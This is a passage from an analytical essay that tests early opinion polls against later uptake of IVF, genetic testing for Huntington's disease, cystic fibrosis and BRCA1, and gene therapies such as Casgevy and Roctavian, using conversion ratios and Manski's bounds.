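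IVF use across US states also seems to follow insurance coverage more closely than early attitudes. USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* reports that in 2022 IVF accounted for 6.2% of births in Massachusetts, 5.6% in New Jersey, 5% in Connecticut and 4.6% in New York, but less than 1% in the lowest states. The highest rate was 7.3%, in Washington DC. The four high-rate states all require at least some insurers to cover IVF. In 1978, however, Gallup found that people in the West were the most willing to use it (63%), compared with 54% in the East. The four states are also prosperous and have older mothers, which may explain some of the difference.

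Multiplying national IVF use by the ratio of the Massachusetts rate to the national average gives a rough upper estimate of what insurance could do. The share of American women aged 20 to 49 who have had IVF would be 3.8% instead of 1.6%, and the ratio in the third row of the table would rise from 0.28 to about 0.67, closing much of the gap but not all of it.

Australia's experience gives some support to the funding explanation. Kovacs and colleagues note that until 1990 the government had no specific funding for IVF, although patients could claim back part of the cost as ordinary medical treatment. Medicare, the public health insurer, later paid rebates for it, and IVF reached 2% of births in Australia long before it did in the United States. In the United States, federal money for IVF research was blocked from the 1970s, and The Conversation reported some forty years later that it was still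 unavailable. The block affected research more than patients' bills, so it explains a slow start better than low use today.

#### Success rates

Gallup told its respondents to assume success, which real patients cannot do. A paper in the Board's appendix cites an estimate that Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed the method, had lost about 200 transferred embryos before Louise Brown. HEW's report concluded that the procedure did not yet appear very effective. Twenty-five years later, Kiefer put a couple's chance of conceiving at about one in four.

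The chance that IVF will work now depends mostly on the woman's age. According to SART's *National Summary Report 2023* (2025), about 53 in every 100 intended egg retrievals led to a live delivery for women under 35 using their own eggs, compared with about 4 in 100 for women over 42. If the odds stayed constant, the younger women would need an average of about two attempts per baby and the older women about 25. A woman can sincerely say she would have an operation that was certain to work and still decline one that fails 96 times in 100, especially if she has to pay for each attempt.

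Respondents may not allow for the chance that IVF fails, even when a question doesn't tell them to assume success. *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology* surveyed more than 6,000 people in six European countries and found that they overestimated how often IVF works.

Higher success rates probably attract patients, but they do not explain the recent growth in American IVF use on their own. Between 2022 and 2024, cycles at SART clinics rose by 15% and babies by 9%. In some of the extra cycles, clinics only froze eggs or embryos for later, which temporarily lowers the number of babies per cycle.

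#### Treatments that come first

Women usually try other treatments before IVF. Of the women in Nugent and Chandra's survey, 6.9% had had infertility tests (or their partner had), 4.5% had taken ovulation drugs, 2.0% had had artificial insemination and 1.6% had had IVF. A woman who conceives on ovulation drugs no longer meets the condition in Gallup's question, so she should be excluded from the denominator, and her not having IVF is not evidence against Gallup's survey. Women in 1978 expected this order of treatment, and 75% in the Harris survey would allow IVF only after all other methods had failed.

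This explanation seems to me the most important. Narrowing the group from all women to those who have had medical help raises the ratio tenfold, and narrowing it further to those who have taken drugs more than doubles it again. Copying Massachusetts would raise the ratio by a factor of about 2.4.

Adoption was the other alternative. If the forecast had used the 21% in the Harris survey who preferred IVF to adoption, instead of the 55% who would consider IVF, the ratio for women who had sought medical help would have been 0.73 instead of 0.28. This fits the finding of Morwitz and colleagues that intentions predict purchases better when people judge several products side by side, but it could also be luck. Witnesses told the Board that the waiting list for adopting an infant was very long, so some women who preferred adoption may have turned to IVF because they could not adopt.

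### Whether approval came before use

The only earlier American poll that writers regularly mention is a Harris poll from 1969, nine years before the first IVF birth. Only second-hand accounts of it seem to survive. In his Reason column *From Yuck to Yippee*, the science writer Ronald Bailey says that a majority thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", but he gives neither a percentage nor the wording. Bailey sees a swift change from revulsion to approval once a healthy baby arrived. He may be right, but the Harris and Gallup polls asked different questions. Someone who thought in 1969 that IVF was against God's will could, without changing their mind, have told Gallup in 1978 that childless couples should have the choice.

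Most Americans approved of IVF before it was used in the United States. Gallup found 60% approval more than three years before the first American IVF baby was born.

Australia has a much better record, because the Morgan polling company put the same question to about 1,000 people in each of 14 surveys between July 1981 and November 2001. It asked whether they approved of IVF to help married couples who could not have children. Kovacs and colleagues, who included the pollster and one of the doctors behind the first Australian IVF pregnancies, report that 77% approved in 1981. Approval fell by eight points the following year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, and reached 86% in 2001.

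Kovacs and colleagues describe approval of IVF in Australia as a rising trend, but most of the rise seems to have come late. Approval averaged 74.8% across the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997, slightly below the first result, and 85.6% in the surveys of 2000 and 2001. IVF therefore went from a handful of births to a routine treatment while approval stayed at about three quarters. The later increase came after many Australians had met a family with an IVF child. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that familiarity and media coverage raised approval, which is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from that of a general loosening of attitudes.

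Approval rose more for uses that less than half the public had approved of at first. Approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993. Between 1993 and 2000, approval of donor sperm rose from 18% to 38% for single women and from 7% to 31% for lesbian women. Support for paying for IVF through Medicare or health insurance was already 70% in 1981, and was 79% in 2000.

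In May 2024, Gallup found that 82% of American adults considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% considered it morally wrong, according to Beliefnet. In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll cited by The Conversation, 12% had called it morally wrong. Opposition barely changed while IVF's share of births nearly doubled, so changing moral views can't account for much of that growth.

People remain divided over destroying embryos. In 1978, 40% of the women Harris interviewed would not have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard the spare ones. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), about six in ten adults favoured protecting access to IVF, but a quarter wanted to make it illegal to destroy embryos created in the process, and four in ten took no side. Gallup noted that many Republican politicians who wanted legal rights for embryos also said they supported IVF, although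 clinics commonly dispose of unused embryos.

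## Genetic tests: Huntington's disease, cystic fibrosis, breast cancer and mail-order kits

The 1978 IVF polls are hard to check against later use because nobody counted the people the question applied to. Surveys about testing for Huntington's disease are easier to check. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of having inherited it, so researchers could find people at risk, ask them whether they would take a test, and later compare their answers with the number of tests that clinics ran.

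### Huntington's disease

A predictive test for Huntington's disease became available in 1986, and a simpler direct test replaced it in 1993. Before clinics offered testing, several research teams each surveyed 55 to 155 people at risk, and 63% to 79% said they would take a test. The margin of error for a sample of 55 is more than ten percentage points, but every survey found a clear majority. In the largest, 63.2% of 155 people at 50% risk said they would take the test even if no specific treatment was available.

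The table compares a stated willingness of 66%, near the low end of those surveys, with the uptake researchers later measured. Most of the figures come from Baig and colleagues' comparison.

| Population | Years | Tests | Uptake | Conversion ratio | How researchers counted the at-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1993–99 | 409 | 5% | 0.08 | Fixed number |
| Greece | 1995–2008 | 256 | 8.6% | 0.13 | Fixed number |
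| Montreal | 1994–2008 | 135 | 9.2% | 0.14 | Fixed number |
| Northern Ireland | 1990–2009 | 212 | 12.3–14.6% | 0.19–0.22 | Growing number |
| Victoria, Australia | 1996–2003 | 333 | 13.0–15.4% | 0.20–0.23 | Growing number |
| United Kingdom | 1994–2014 | about 8,400 | 17.4% | 0.26 | Growing number |
| Canada | 1987–2000 | 1,061 | 18% | 0.27 | Fixed number |
| Netherlands | 1987–97 | 752 | 24% | 0.36 | People on a register |
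| Slovenia | 1997–2007 | 68 | 44.7% | 0.68 | People on registers and in medical records |

The estimates for Northern Ireland, Victoria and the United Kingdom are probably the best, because only they allow for growth in the at-risk group. The Dutch figure is too high both because it ignores this growth and because the researchers counted tests on people at 25% risk but left those people out of the denominator.

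#### Counting the people at risk

Few places have a complete register of people at risk, so researchers usually estimate their number from the number of patients. Tassicker, Teltscher and colleagues (2009), in *Problems assessing uptake of Huntington disease predictive testing and a proposed solution*, found 4.2 people at 50% risk for every diagnosed patient in Victoria, fewer than the five that geneticists had assumed on theoretical grounds. Baig and colleagues used this ratio for the United Kingdom. With rounded numbers, the calculation goes like this:

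1. There were about 45 million British adults in 1994. At 12.3 patients per 100,000 adults, about 5,500 had the disease.
2. Multiplying by 4.2 gives about 23,000 people at 50% risk at the start.
3. Patients live for an average of 18.8 years after their symptoms begin. If the number of patients is steady, about one in 19 is new each year, so about 1,200 more people a year find themselves at 50% risk. Over 21 years that adds about 26,000.
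4. Clinics ran about 8,400 tests on adults at 50% risk. Dividing by 49,000 gives about 17%.

Leaving out the third step would give 37%. Tassicker and colleagues found the same effect in Victoria, where the old method gave 35%. Either figure would put the conversion ratio just over 0.5 and make the surveys look like much better predictors of uptake than they were.

The third step also has the drawback of adding people who joined the group recently and have had little time to decide, so it understates how many will eventually take the test. From 1999 to 2014 British clinics ran an average of 362 tests a year on adults at 50% risk, while about 1,300 people a year joined the group (the population had grown by then). If both numbers stayed the same, about 28% of people at risk would eventually take the test.

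#### Whether the surveys could still have been right

When 66% of people say yes, Manski's lower limit on uptake is 33%, nearly twice the British uptake of 17.4%. Even the lifetime estimate of 28% is below that limit.

The number of patients is uncertain, and fewer patients would mean fewer people at risk and therefore higher uptake. Two studies of British general practice records, published in 2011 and 2013, gave 5.96 and 12.3 patients per 100,000. The lower figure covers the whole population, including children, who rarely have the disease, so it is equivalent to about 8 per 100,000 adults. Baig and colleagues recalculated uptake for several values, and 8 per 100,000 gave the highest result, 26.8%. That is still below the lower limit for every survey, since even the lowest yes share, 63.2%, implies uptake of at least 31.6%.

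Some people don't know they are at risk because nobody has told them that a relative has the disease. They could not have answered the surveys and don't belong in the eligible population. If only half of the people at risk knew, uptake among them would be about 35%, above Manski's lower limit. Uptake that high seems unlikely. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) put uptake among Americans who know they are at risk at only 10 to 15%. In the Netherlands, where researchers divided by the number of people already on a register, uptake was 24%, which is an overestimate. The Slovenian result suggests otherwise, but it is based on 68 tests.

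Two of these errors together could close the gap. If there were 8 patients per 100,000 adults and a fifth of the people at risk did not know they were at risk, uptake among the rest would be about 33%. But both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, and the uptake figures from Northern Ireland and Victoria are lower than the British one.

More time has not raised uptake much either. Morrison, Harding-Lester and Bradley (2010), in *Uptake of Huntington disease predictive testing in a complete population*, used Northern Ireland's register of affected families to estimate uptake at 12.3 to 14.6% in 2001 and 14.7% after 20 years of testing. British clinics ran an average of 535 tests a year on adults at 50% risk from 1994 to 1998, well above the later figure of 362, which suggests that the keenest people were tested early.

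The surveys fit the bounds only if respondents said yes whenever they saw at least a 26% chance of taking the test. They may have done so, particularly if yes felt like the braver answer. They may also have misjudged themselves, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

#### Why people did not take the test

Anderson, Eberly and colleagues (2019), in *The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease*, asked 733 people at risk why they had not taken the test. All 733 belonged to the Prospective Huntington At-Risk Observational Study (PHAROS), which ran from 1999 to 2008 and enrolled 1,001 people who had chosen not to learn whether they carried the mutation. The lack of an effective treatment or cure was cited by 66%, and the same share cited being unable to undo the knowledge. Most were not concerned about how long the testing process took (61%) or how burdensome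 it was (59%).

The 155 people surveyed earlier had been told there might be no treatment, and 63% of them still wanted the test. They probably gave the lack of treatment less weight while the test was hypothetical, because it could not yet give them bad news.

Some people also withdrew after approaching a clinic. *1993–2014*, a study of two decades of testing at the University of Genoa, covers 120 applicants who filled in a questionnaire about their motives. Only 70 of them completed the testing protocol. The main motive for testing was the need to know, which 65% mentioned, and the main reason against it was that a bad result would be hard to accept. Only two of those who withdrew cited the complexity of the protocol. Since 42% of applicants dropped out, a survey of people who have not yet applied will probably overstate uptake by much more than a count of applicants would.

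Their fears had some basis, though less than doctors expected. Marteau and Croyle (1998), in *The new genetics*, reviewed the early research and found that the predicted catastrophic reactions, including suicide, had not happened. People who learned that they had the mutation were on the whole somewhat less distressed than before, because they were no longer uncertain. The later PHAROS results are less reassuring, since depression stayed the same or increased in 64% of participants who took the test and had the mutation.

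Other people may have been waiting for a treatment. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, 53% expected one that would postpone the onset of the disease within ten years, and 36% expected one that would prevent it. Those ten years ended by 2018 at the latest, and no such treatment had arrived. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* (2026) describes a therapy that could become the first approved treatment designed to slow the disease. The American regulator aims to decide by 1 May 2027. If it approves the treatment and people without symptoms can have it, testing should rise, and researchers will be able to see how much of the gap was due to the lack of treatment.

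#### People who said no

Some researchers have concluded that people who say they won't take a test are much more likely to do as they say than people who say they will. Langston, Johnston and colleagues (2008), in *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, planned a survey on testing for Paget's disease, a bone disorder, and used evidence from Huntington's disease to justify asking about intentions. Citing a 1993 article by Quaid and Morris, they wrote that none of the people who had not intended to take the Huntington's test went on to take it, and concluded that intentions "can very accurately identify those who will definitely not take a test".

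The PHAROS results contradict the general conclusion. All 1,001 participants joined without having taken the test and with no plans to take it, but 104 of them (10%) took it during the study, according to *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease*. Among participants with the mutation, those who took the test were older and had more involuntary movements and behavioural symptoms when they joined than those who did not. Early signs of the disease may have changed their decision, and nobody could have known about those signs when answering a survey years before.

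Both findings can be correct. Suppose one in ten people who say they would refuse the test eventually takes it. If a third of 55 people surveyed say no, there are only about 18 refusers, and there is roughly a 14% chance that none of them will ever take the test. If the researchers stop following them when only one refuser in twenty has taken it, the chance of seeing none rises to about 40%. Finding no test-takers in such a small group is therefore weak evidence that refusals are final.

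The PHAROS rate also allows a rough estimate of how well people's answers predicted who would take the test. If 34% of people at risk say no and 10% of them take the test, they contribute about 3.5 percentage points of the 17.4% who do. The remaining 14 points must come from the 66% who say yes, so about 21% of them take it. Someone who said yes would be about twice as likely to take the test as someone who said no, and about a fifth of the people tested would have said no earlier. The two rates come from different countries and periods, and the people in PHAROS had already gone years without using an available test, so refusers in the 1980s may have been easier to persuade.

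Some refusals also evidently reflected the test on offer rather than a fixed view about testing. Shortly before the direct test for Huntington's disease arrived, researchers asked participants in a Canadian study of Huntington's testing whether they would use it. Of those who had turned down the earlier test, 46% said they would come back for the new one. Most of them probably did not come back, since Canadian uptake remained at 18% or below.

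### Cystic fibrosis

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that mainly damages the lungs and digestive system. People with one copy of the faulty gene, called carriers, are healthy, but each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of having the disease. A carrier test therefore gives people information about their future children rather than about their own health, and it could be useful to nearly anyone who might have children.

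When health services invite people for carrier testing by letter, fewer than 10% come forward, according to Marteau and Croyle. Many more accept when someone offers the test face to face, and more still when they can have it immediately. The disease, the test and the kind of person are the same in each case, so differences in attitude can't easily explain the differences in uptake.

A conversion ratio therefore depends as much on how a test is offered as on the survey. Suppose 60% of the patients at a medical practice tell an interviewer that they would take a carrier test. If the practice then invites its patients by letter and 9% come, the ratio is 0.15. If a nurse instead offers the test to every patient who comes in and 54% accept, the ratio is 0.9. The survey could not have predicted both results unless its question said how the test would be offered.

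Most survey questions probably resemble the personal offer more than the invitation by letter. An interviewer asks, the respondent has to answer on the spot, and saying yes takes no effort. People invited by letter have to remember the invitation, make an appointment and travel. Surveys may therefore predict uptake reasonably well for tests that doctors offer during a visit, but badly for tests that people have to seek out.

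High uptake of a test does not always mean that more people got what they wanted. Marteau and Croyle note some evidence that the ways of offering a test that produce the highest uptake lead people to decide with less information. They suggest that high uptake may be the right goal where there is an effective treatment, but that the quality of the decision may matter more where doctors can offer only an abortion. They also report lower uptake of the cystic fibrosis test in the United States than in Britain, which they think may reflect more negative attitudes to abortion and greater worry about insurance. Approval questions measure attitudes like those to abortion, so approval may have helped to predict use in this case.

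Huntington's clinics make people wait for a test rather than offering it on the spot. Marteau and Croyle describe good practice as leaving at least a day between offering a genetic test and taking the blood, with counselling before and after. The delay is meant to give people time to withdraw. Few people in PHAROS or at Genoa gave the procedure as their reason for not taking the test, but a delay may affect people more than they notice. Similarly, people in the cystic fibrosis programmes could leave a letter unanswered without thinking of letters as a burden.

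### Breast cancer and other inherited cancers

Mutations in the BRCA1 gene greatly raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and men who carry them can pass them on. A woman with a mutation can have more frequent screening or preventive surgery, so a positive result is more useful than one for Huntington's disease.

Stated and actual uptake are much closer for breast cancer gene tests. A 2006 review of 40 studies by Ropka and colleagues found that an average of 66% of people said they would take a test, and an average of 59% of those actually offered one took it, a ratio of 0.89. The stated figure for Huntington's disease was also 66%, but actual uptake was much lower.

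That comparison makes the surveys look more accurate than they are, because the two averages describe different people. Anyone can answer a hypothetical question, including people at ordinary risk who would never qualify for a test. Uptake can be measured only among people whom a clinic has offered a test, and these are mostly members of affected families already in touch with a genetics service. High uptake among the people whom clinics chose could hide an overestimate by people at ordinary risk.

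In *Uptake and impact of predictive testing*, Craufurd, Binchy and Evans (1997) compared more similar groups and found a larger gap. Several surveys had suggested very high demand for BRCA1 testing among people at risk. Of 70 at-risk people from five families, 52.9% took the test. But even if all 70 had said in advance that they would take it, the conversion ratio would have been 0.53, which is within Manski's limits, unlike the ratio for Huntington's disease.

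#### Treatment and uptake

Marteau and Croyle argue that people are more likely to take a genetic test when they can do something about the result. They put uptake at about 10% for Huntington's disease, about 50% for breast cancer and about 80% for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer and can be treated effectively.

Evans, Maher and colleagues (1997), in *Uptake of genetic testing for cancer predisposition*, reported similarly high uptake in Manchester and Cambridge for rarer inherited cancer syndromes, including polyposis and von Hippel-Lindau disease, which causes tumours in several organs. In their study, 93% of women and 77% of men took the test.

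Some of the difference comes from how the studies counted the people eligible for testing. Evans and colleagues drew on genetic registers, so they counted only people already known to a genetics department, whereas the Huntington's figures of 10 to 17% include people who had never had contact with one. Counting from registers inflates uptake, but even the Dutch register figure for Huntington's disease was only 24%. A difference in counting could not plausibly turn 24% into 80%, so most of the gap seems to be real.

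Treatment may not be the whole cause. The diseases also differ in when they begin, how certain a mutation makes them, and what people have seen happen to their relatives. BRCA1 carriers may never develop cancer, while someone with the full Huntington's mutation will develop the disease unless they die of something else first. A bad Huntington's result is therefore more final as well as less useful, and comparing the diseases cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A new treatment for Huntington's disease would make them easier to separate, because the certainty would stay the same.

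Treatment also helps to explain why the surveys were wrong about Huntington's disease but not about breast cancer. A woman asked about a BRCA1 test can picture the result leading to an operation or a scan, as a real result would. Someone asked about a Huntington's test can easily picture the relief of good news, and the most common reason people gave British clinics for taking the test was to reduce uncertainty (70.5%). People don't have to think seriously about living with bad news until the appointment is close.

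#### Who says yes and who takes the test

Women are more likely than men to take these tests. In the BRCA1 families that Craufurd and colleagues studied, 61.9% of women and 39.3% of men took the test. Women also took 55.7% of British tests for Huntington's disease, which affects both sexes equally. A survey that reached mostly women would therefore overstate uptake for a whole family.

Craufurd and colleagues found higher uptake among people who thought their own risk was high. But people whose mother or sister had the disease were less likely to take the test than people whose risk came through an unaffected father. The researchers suggest that traumatic experience of the disease may affect attitudes to testing. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the people closest to a disease will be the keenest to take a test for it.

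People who decline a cancer gene test often reconsider, much like those who refused the Huntington's test. *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting* describes interviews with ten patients who had turned one down. Only two said they would make the same decision again, and both gave the psychological consequences as their main concern. The other eight would have changed their minds or were unsure. Three asked for the test after being invited to the interview, one of them immediately after the first email. Ten volunteers are too few for an estimate, and people who had changed their minds may have been keener to talk. One man compared his decision to answering a pop-up request on a computer, which he accepts about half the time. Someone like him has about a 50% chance of taking a test, so his answer to a yes-or-no question would be almost random.

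### Mail-order kits

Several companies sell genetic tests directly to the public. The customer posts a saliva sample and reads the results online, without a doctor's referral or the counselling that Huntington's clinics provide. Buying a kit takes little effort, which removes one obstacle between people saying they would take a test and taking it, but nobody offers them the kit in person. The eligible population is roughly every adult who can afford one.

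The size of the eligible population makes uptake of genetic tests easier to interpret than uptake of IVF, but it doesn't make people's stated willingness to be tested more stable. *Australians' views and experience of personal genomic testing* reports a survey that asked people who had never had a genetic test whether they would consider one, then asked again at the end of the questionnaire. Of the 1,866 who answered, 785 (42%) changed their answer. Most of these (657) had first said they would not consider a test. By the end, 304 of them would consider one and 353 were unsure.

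Even if the other 128 people who changed their answer had all moved away from considering a test, the share who would consider one would still have risen by about nine percentage points between the first question and the last. In between, the respondents had only answered more questions about genetic testing. Asking people questions can evidently change their stated willingness as well as what they buy.

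The survey's respondents were probably also more interested in genetics than most Australians. More than a fifth of those who completed it, 529 people, had already had some kind of genetic test. About three quarters of these were satisfied with their decision and only seven were dissatisfied, but satisfaction among people who chose to be tested is weak evidence of how many others will do the same.

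A company's forecast would start at least nine points higher or lower depending on whether it used the first question or the last, even though the same people answered both on the same day. A purchase rate borrowed from earlier surveys would apply only if those surveys had asked about willingness at the same stage of the questionnaire.

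## Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing the DNA in a patient's cells, either by adding a working copy of a gene or editing the DNA already there. Doctors can send the new gene into the body inside a disabled virus, or take cells out, change them in a laboratory and put them back.

The gene therapies on sale change only the patient's own cells, so the patient's children don't inherit the change. But a child born from an altered egg, sperm or early embryo could pass the change on. *Human Gene Therapy* (1984), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared treating a patient's own cells to ordinary medicine and found no agreement about inherited changes.

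### The polls of 1986 and 1992

In autumn 1986 Louis Harris, the firm that had polled women about IVF in 1978, interviewed 1,273 American adults for the same office, which published the results in *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987). In 1992 Harris repeated many of the questions with 1,032 adults for the March of Dimes, a charity concerned with birth defects, which reported the results in *Genetic testing and gene therapy* (1992).

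Both polls asked about personal use as well as approval. On approval, Harris asked how people felt about scientists changing the makeup of human cells for various purposes. On personal use, it asked how willing people would be to have therapy to correct their genes if tests showed they were likely to get a serious or fatal genetic disease later in life. A second willingness question was about a child with a usually fatal genetic disease. Macer, Akiyama and colleagues, who used both willingness questions in a ten-country survey in 1993, compared the answers from 1986 and 1992.

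| Answer | 1986 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of changing cells to cure a usually fatal disease | 83% | 87% |
| Approve of changing cells to stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease | 84% | 84% |
| Approve of changing cells to reduce the risk of a fatal disease later in life | 77% | 78% |
| Willing to have the therapy themselves | 78% | 79% |
| *of whom "very willing"* | *35%* | *30%* |
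| Willing for their child to have it | 86% | 88% |
| *of whom "very willing"* | *51%* | *52%* |

The italic rows are shares of all respondents. More than half of the people who would have the therapy themselves said they were only "somewhat willing", an answer that a company forecasting sales would discount heavily. Approval also depended on the purpose. In the March of Dimes poll, it fell to 66% for preventing an inherited disease that was not usually fatal, and to less than half for improving children's intelligence or looks.

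Moral views predicted people's willingness to use gene therapy much less well than their willingness to use IVF. In 1986, 42% said that changing the genetic makeup of human cells was morally wrong. Of these people, 68% said they would have the therapy themselves and 79% would let their child have it, whereas in 1978 only 6% of people who opposed IVF said they would use it. One likely reason is that Harris's question presented gene therapy as the alternative to a serious or fatal illness. The moral question was also abstract, and the Office of Technology Assessment noticed throughout the survey that people liked genetic engineering much better when the interviewer named a specific use.

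In 1992, 60% of respondents had heard or read almost nothing about gene therapy, and 36% thought it meant replacing a gene so that their children would not get a disease. This confusion may explain why few people objected to inherited changes in 1986. When asked that year about a patient with a usually fatal genetic defect, 62% thought doctors should be allowed to correct both the gene causing the disease and the one that would pass it on, while only 8% would have let them correct just the gene causing the disease.

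Support for inherited changes was much lower in a later poll. *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (2016), by STAT and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reported that 26% of Americans would allow changing the genes of unborn babies to reduce their risk of serious disease. Harris had asked about usually fatal diseases and had not mentioned unborn babies, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is a real change of opinion. Support for treating patients seems to have held up. In the *National Poll* (2019) by the Pacific Research Institute, an American think tank, 83% supported efforts to advance cell and gene therapies.

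Some of the Americans who refused gene therapy in the Harris polls were probably undecided. Only 2% told the telephone interviewers that they did not know whether they would have the therapy. When Macer and colleagues asked Australians by post, 13% did not know. The Australians were about as willing as the Americans (77%), but only 10% were unwilling, compared with 21% of Americans in 1986. The researchers suggest that people may not like to admit on the telephone that they don't know. If that is right, perhaps half of the Americans who refused had not made up their minds. The comparison is rough, though, because only 13% of the Australians who received the questionnaire returned it.

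### From the polls to the first products

When Harris ran the 1986 poll, nobody had successfully treated a patient with gene therapy. A National Academies Press account from that year describes two attempts, neither of which affected the patients. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that doctors might treat a few people with fatal diseases within ten years. This happened four years later, in 1990, when doctors treated Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune deficiency. At a later hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, her good health was presented as proof that the therapy worked, although she had kept taking a conventional drug for the same condition.

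Gene therapies were slow to reach the market. The European Union licensed its first, Glybera, in 2012, for a very rare disorder of fat metabolism. Its maker sold it to only one patient at the full price of about €1 million, and let the licence lapse in 2017. The United States licensed its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in December 2017, 31 years after the first Harris poll in 1986.

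A conversion ratio can't be calculated for the 78% who were willing to have the therapy themselves, because the question described a healthy adult who had learned from a test that they were at risk of a future disease, and no gene therapy on sale seems to be for such adults. The Huntington's treatment that American regulators are now considering would come closest if they allowed people without symptoms to have it, but people would have to take the predictive test to know that they qualified. If 17% of people with the mutation took the test, as in Britain, and 78% of those accepted the therapy, about 13% of people with the mutation would have it.

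Parents now face the situation described in the question about a sick child. Babies with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, usually die before the age of two without treatment, and several thousand children have received a gene therapy for the disease since 2019. This is at least consistent with the 86% of parents and others who said they would accept gene therapy for a sick child.

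### Sickle cell disease

Casgevy, made by the American company Vertex, treats sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain and often early death. A laboratory edits the patient's own blood-forming cells so that they make a healthy form of haemoglobin. Casgevy also treats beta thalassaemia, a related disorder whose most severe form leaves patients dependent on transfusions. In 2023, Britain became the first country to license the treatment.

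Sales of Casgevy reached $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). Each patient has the treatment once, so at the American list price of $2.2 million, those sales represent roughly 45 patients.

About 16,000 Americans with severe sickle cell disease were eligible for Casgevy when the United States licensed it in December 2023. If Vertex had received only half the list price on average, and sales in every quarter since then had matched this quarter's, about 1,000 people would have had the treatment, or 6% of that group. The true share must be lower, because early sales were much smaller and some of those treated live in other countries or have thalassaemia. Lyfgenia, a rival that the United States licensed on the same day, would add some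 patients.

The eligible population is also growing. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) extended its approval to children as young as two. *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* (Pinching, 2026) reports that Britain extended approval to children aged 5 to 11 in November, with public funding in England. Extensions like these lower measured uptake at first. Most of the world's people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa and India, where almost nobody can obtain the therapy, so they are not part of the eligible population.

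### Haemophilia

Haemophilia should allow a closer test, because specialist centres already know most of the people with severe disease. People with haemophilia lack a clotting protein, which is factor VIII in haemophilia A and factor IX in the rarer haemophilia B. Roctavian, a single infusion for haemophilia A, went on sale in the United States in mid-2023 at $2.9 million. Its maker, BioMarin, estimated that about 2,500 of the roughly 6,500 American adults with severe disease were eligible. Many of the rest had antibodies against the virus that carries the gene.

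Very few people received BioMarin's gene therapy Roctavian. pharmaphorum's *BioMarin keeps but scales down Roctavian gene therapy ops* reports that three patients in the United States and two in Italy were treated in the second quarter of 2024. This was an improvement on the previous quarter, when revenue was $800,000, less than the price of one American treatment. BioMarin then cut back its Roctavian operations to the United States, Germany and Italy. Hemophilia News Today's *Biomarin limits Roctavian development to US, Germany, Italy* adds that the company left its factory idle because it had already made enough to meet expected demand.

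In February 2026 BioMarin (2026) announced that it would withdraw Roctavian after failing to find a buyer, and said the decision was unrelated to the therapy's effectiveness or safety. American patients could still receive it until the end of May. BioMarin recorded about $240 million in accounting charges for the withdrawal, including $119 million of written-off inventory (Fierce Pharma, *BioMarin pulls hemophilia gene therapy Roctavian, taking $240M hit*). The company had evidently expected many more customers, so if patients overestimated demand, BioMarin did too.

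The therapies for haemophilia B have done little better. BioPharma Dive reports that Pfizer stopped selling one because of weak demand, and that uptake of another, CSL's Hemgenix, has been slow.

If three Americans a quarter received Roctavian during its three years on sale, about 35 were treated, or 1.4% of the 2,500 eligible. No study seems to have asked haemophilia patients whether they would take a gene therapy and then followed the same people. But under Manski's bounds, uptake could be 1.4% only if fewer than 3% of eligible patients would have said they would have the therapy. If three times as many people were treated, the limit would be about 8%. I doubt that any survey of these patients would have found a share that low.

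Even so, uptake this low would not show that patients had misjudged themselves, because an insurer's refusal and a withdrawal are both shared shocks, which the bounds assume don't happen. Patients also had reason to delay. Someone who has had one of these virus-borne therapies usually can't have another, because the immune system learns to attack the virus. Patients who were willing in principle therefore had good reason to wait for longer-term results or a better product, and the withdrawal came while they were still waiting.

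### Why so few patients had the therapies

Price is the obvious explanation for low uptake, but in rich countries insurers or health services usually decide whether to pay it. After agreeing a price with the German federal authorities, BioMarin still had to negotiate with insurers. By August 2024 it had reached a deal with a new insurer that handled about a quarter of eligible German patients. If no other patients had cover, dividing the number treated by all eligible patients would understate uptake among those with cover about fourfold. A survey of patients can't predict what insurers will do, though a survey of insurers might.

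Survey respondents also seem to give little thought to cost. Macer and colleagues asked people whether they would have gene therapy themselves, and why. Fewer than 2% of any sample mentioned money, while about 8% of New Zealanders and 10% of Australians mentioned health risks. Some who mentioned neither money nor health risks said that it depended on the situation, and one wrote, "I cannot answer by only this information."

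Price can't be the main reason the haemophilia therapies sold so badly, because Casgevy costs nearly as much and its sales are rising fast. Companies still expect insurers to pay such prices. In September 2026, Ultragenyx priced a new therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome, a fatal childhood brain disease, at $3.9 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy* (2026).

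A shortage of treatment centres probably explains much of Casgevy's slow start. Patients need a hospital that can collect their blood-forming cells, send them to a factory and later carry out a transplant. Editing and testing the cells can take up to six months, so each quarter's sales come from people who agreed to treatment long before. It is much more likely that hospitals and factories sped up between 2025 and 2026 than that patients became six times more willing to be treated. A survey of hospitals could have measured this capacity, but a poll of the public could not.

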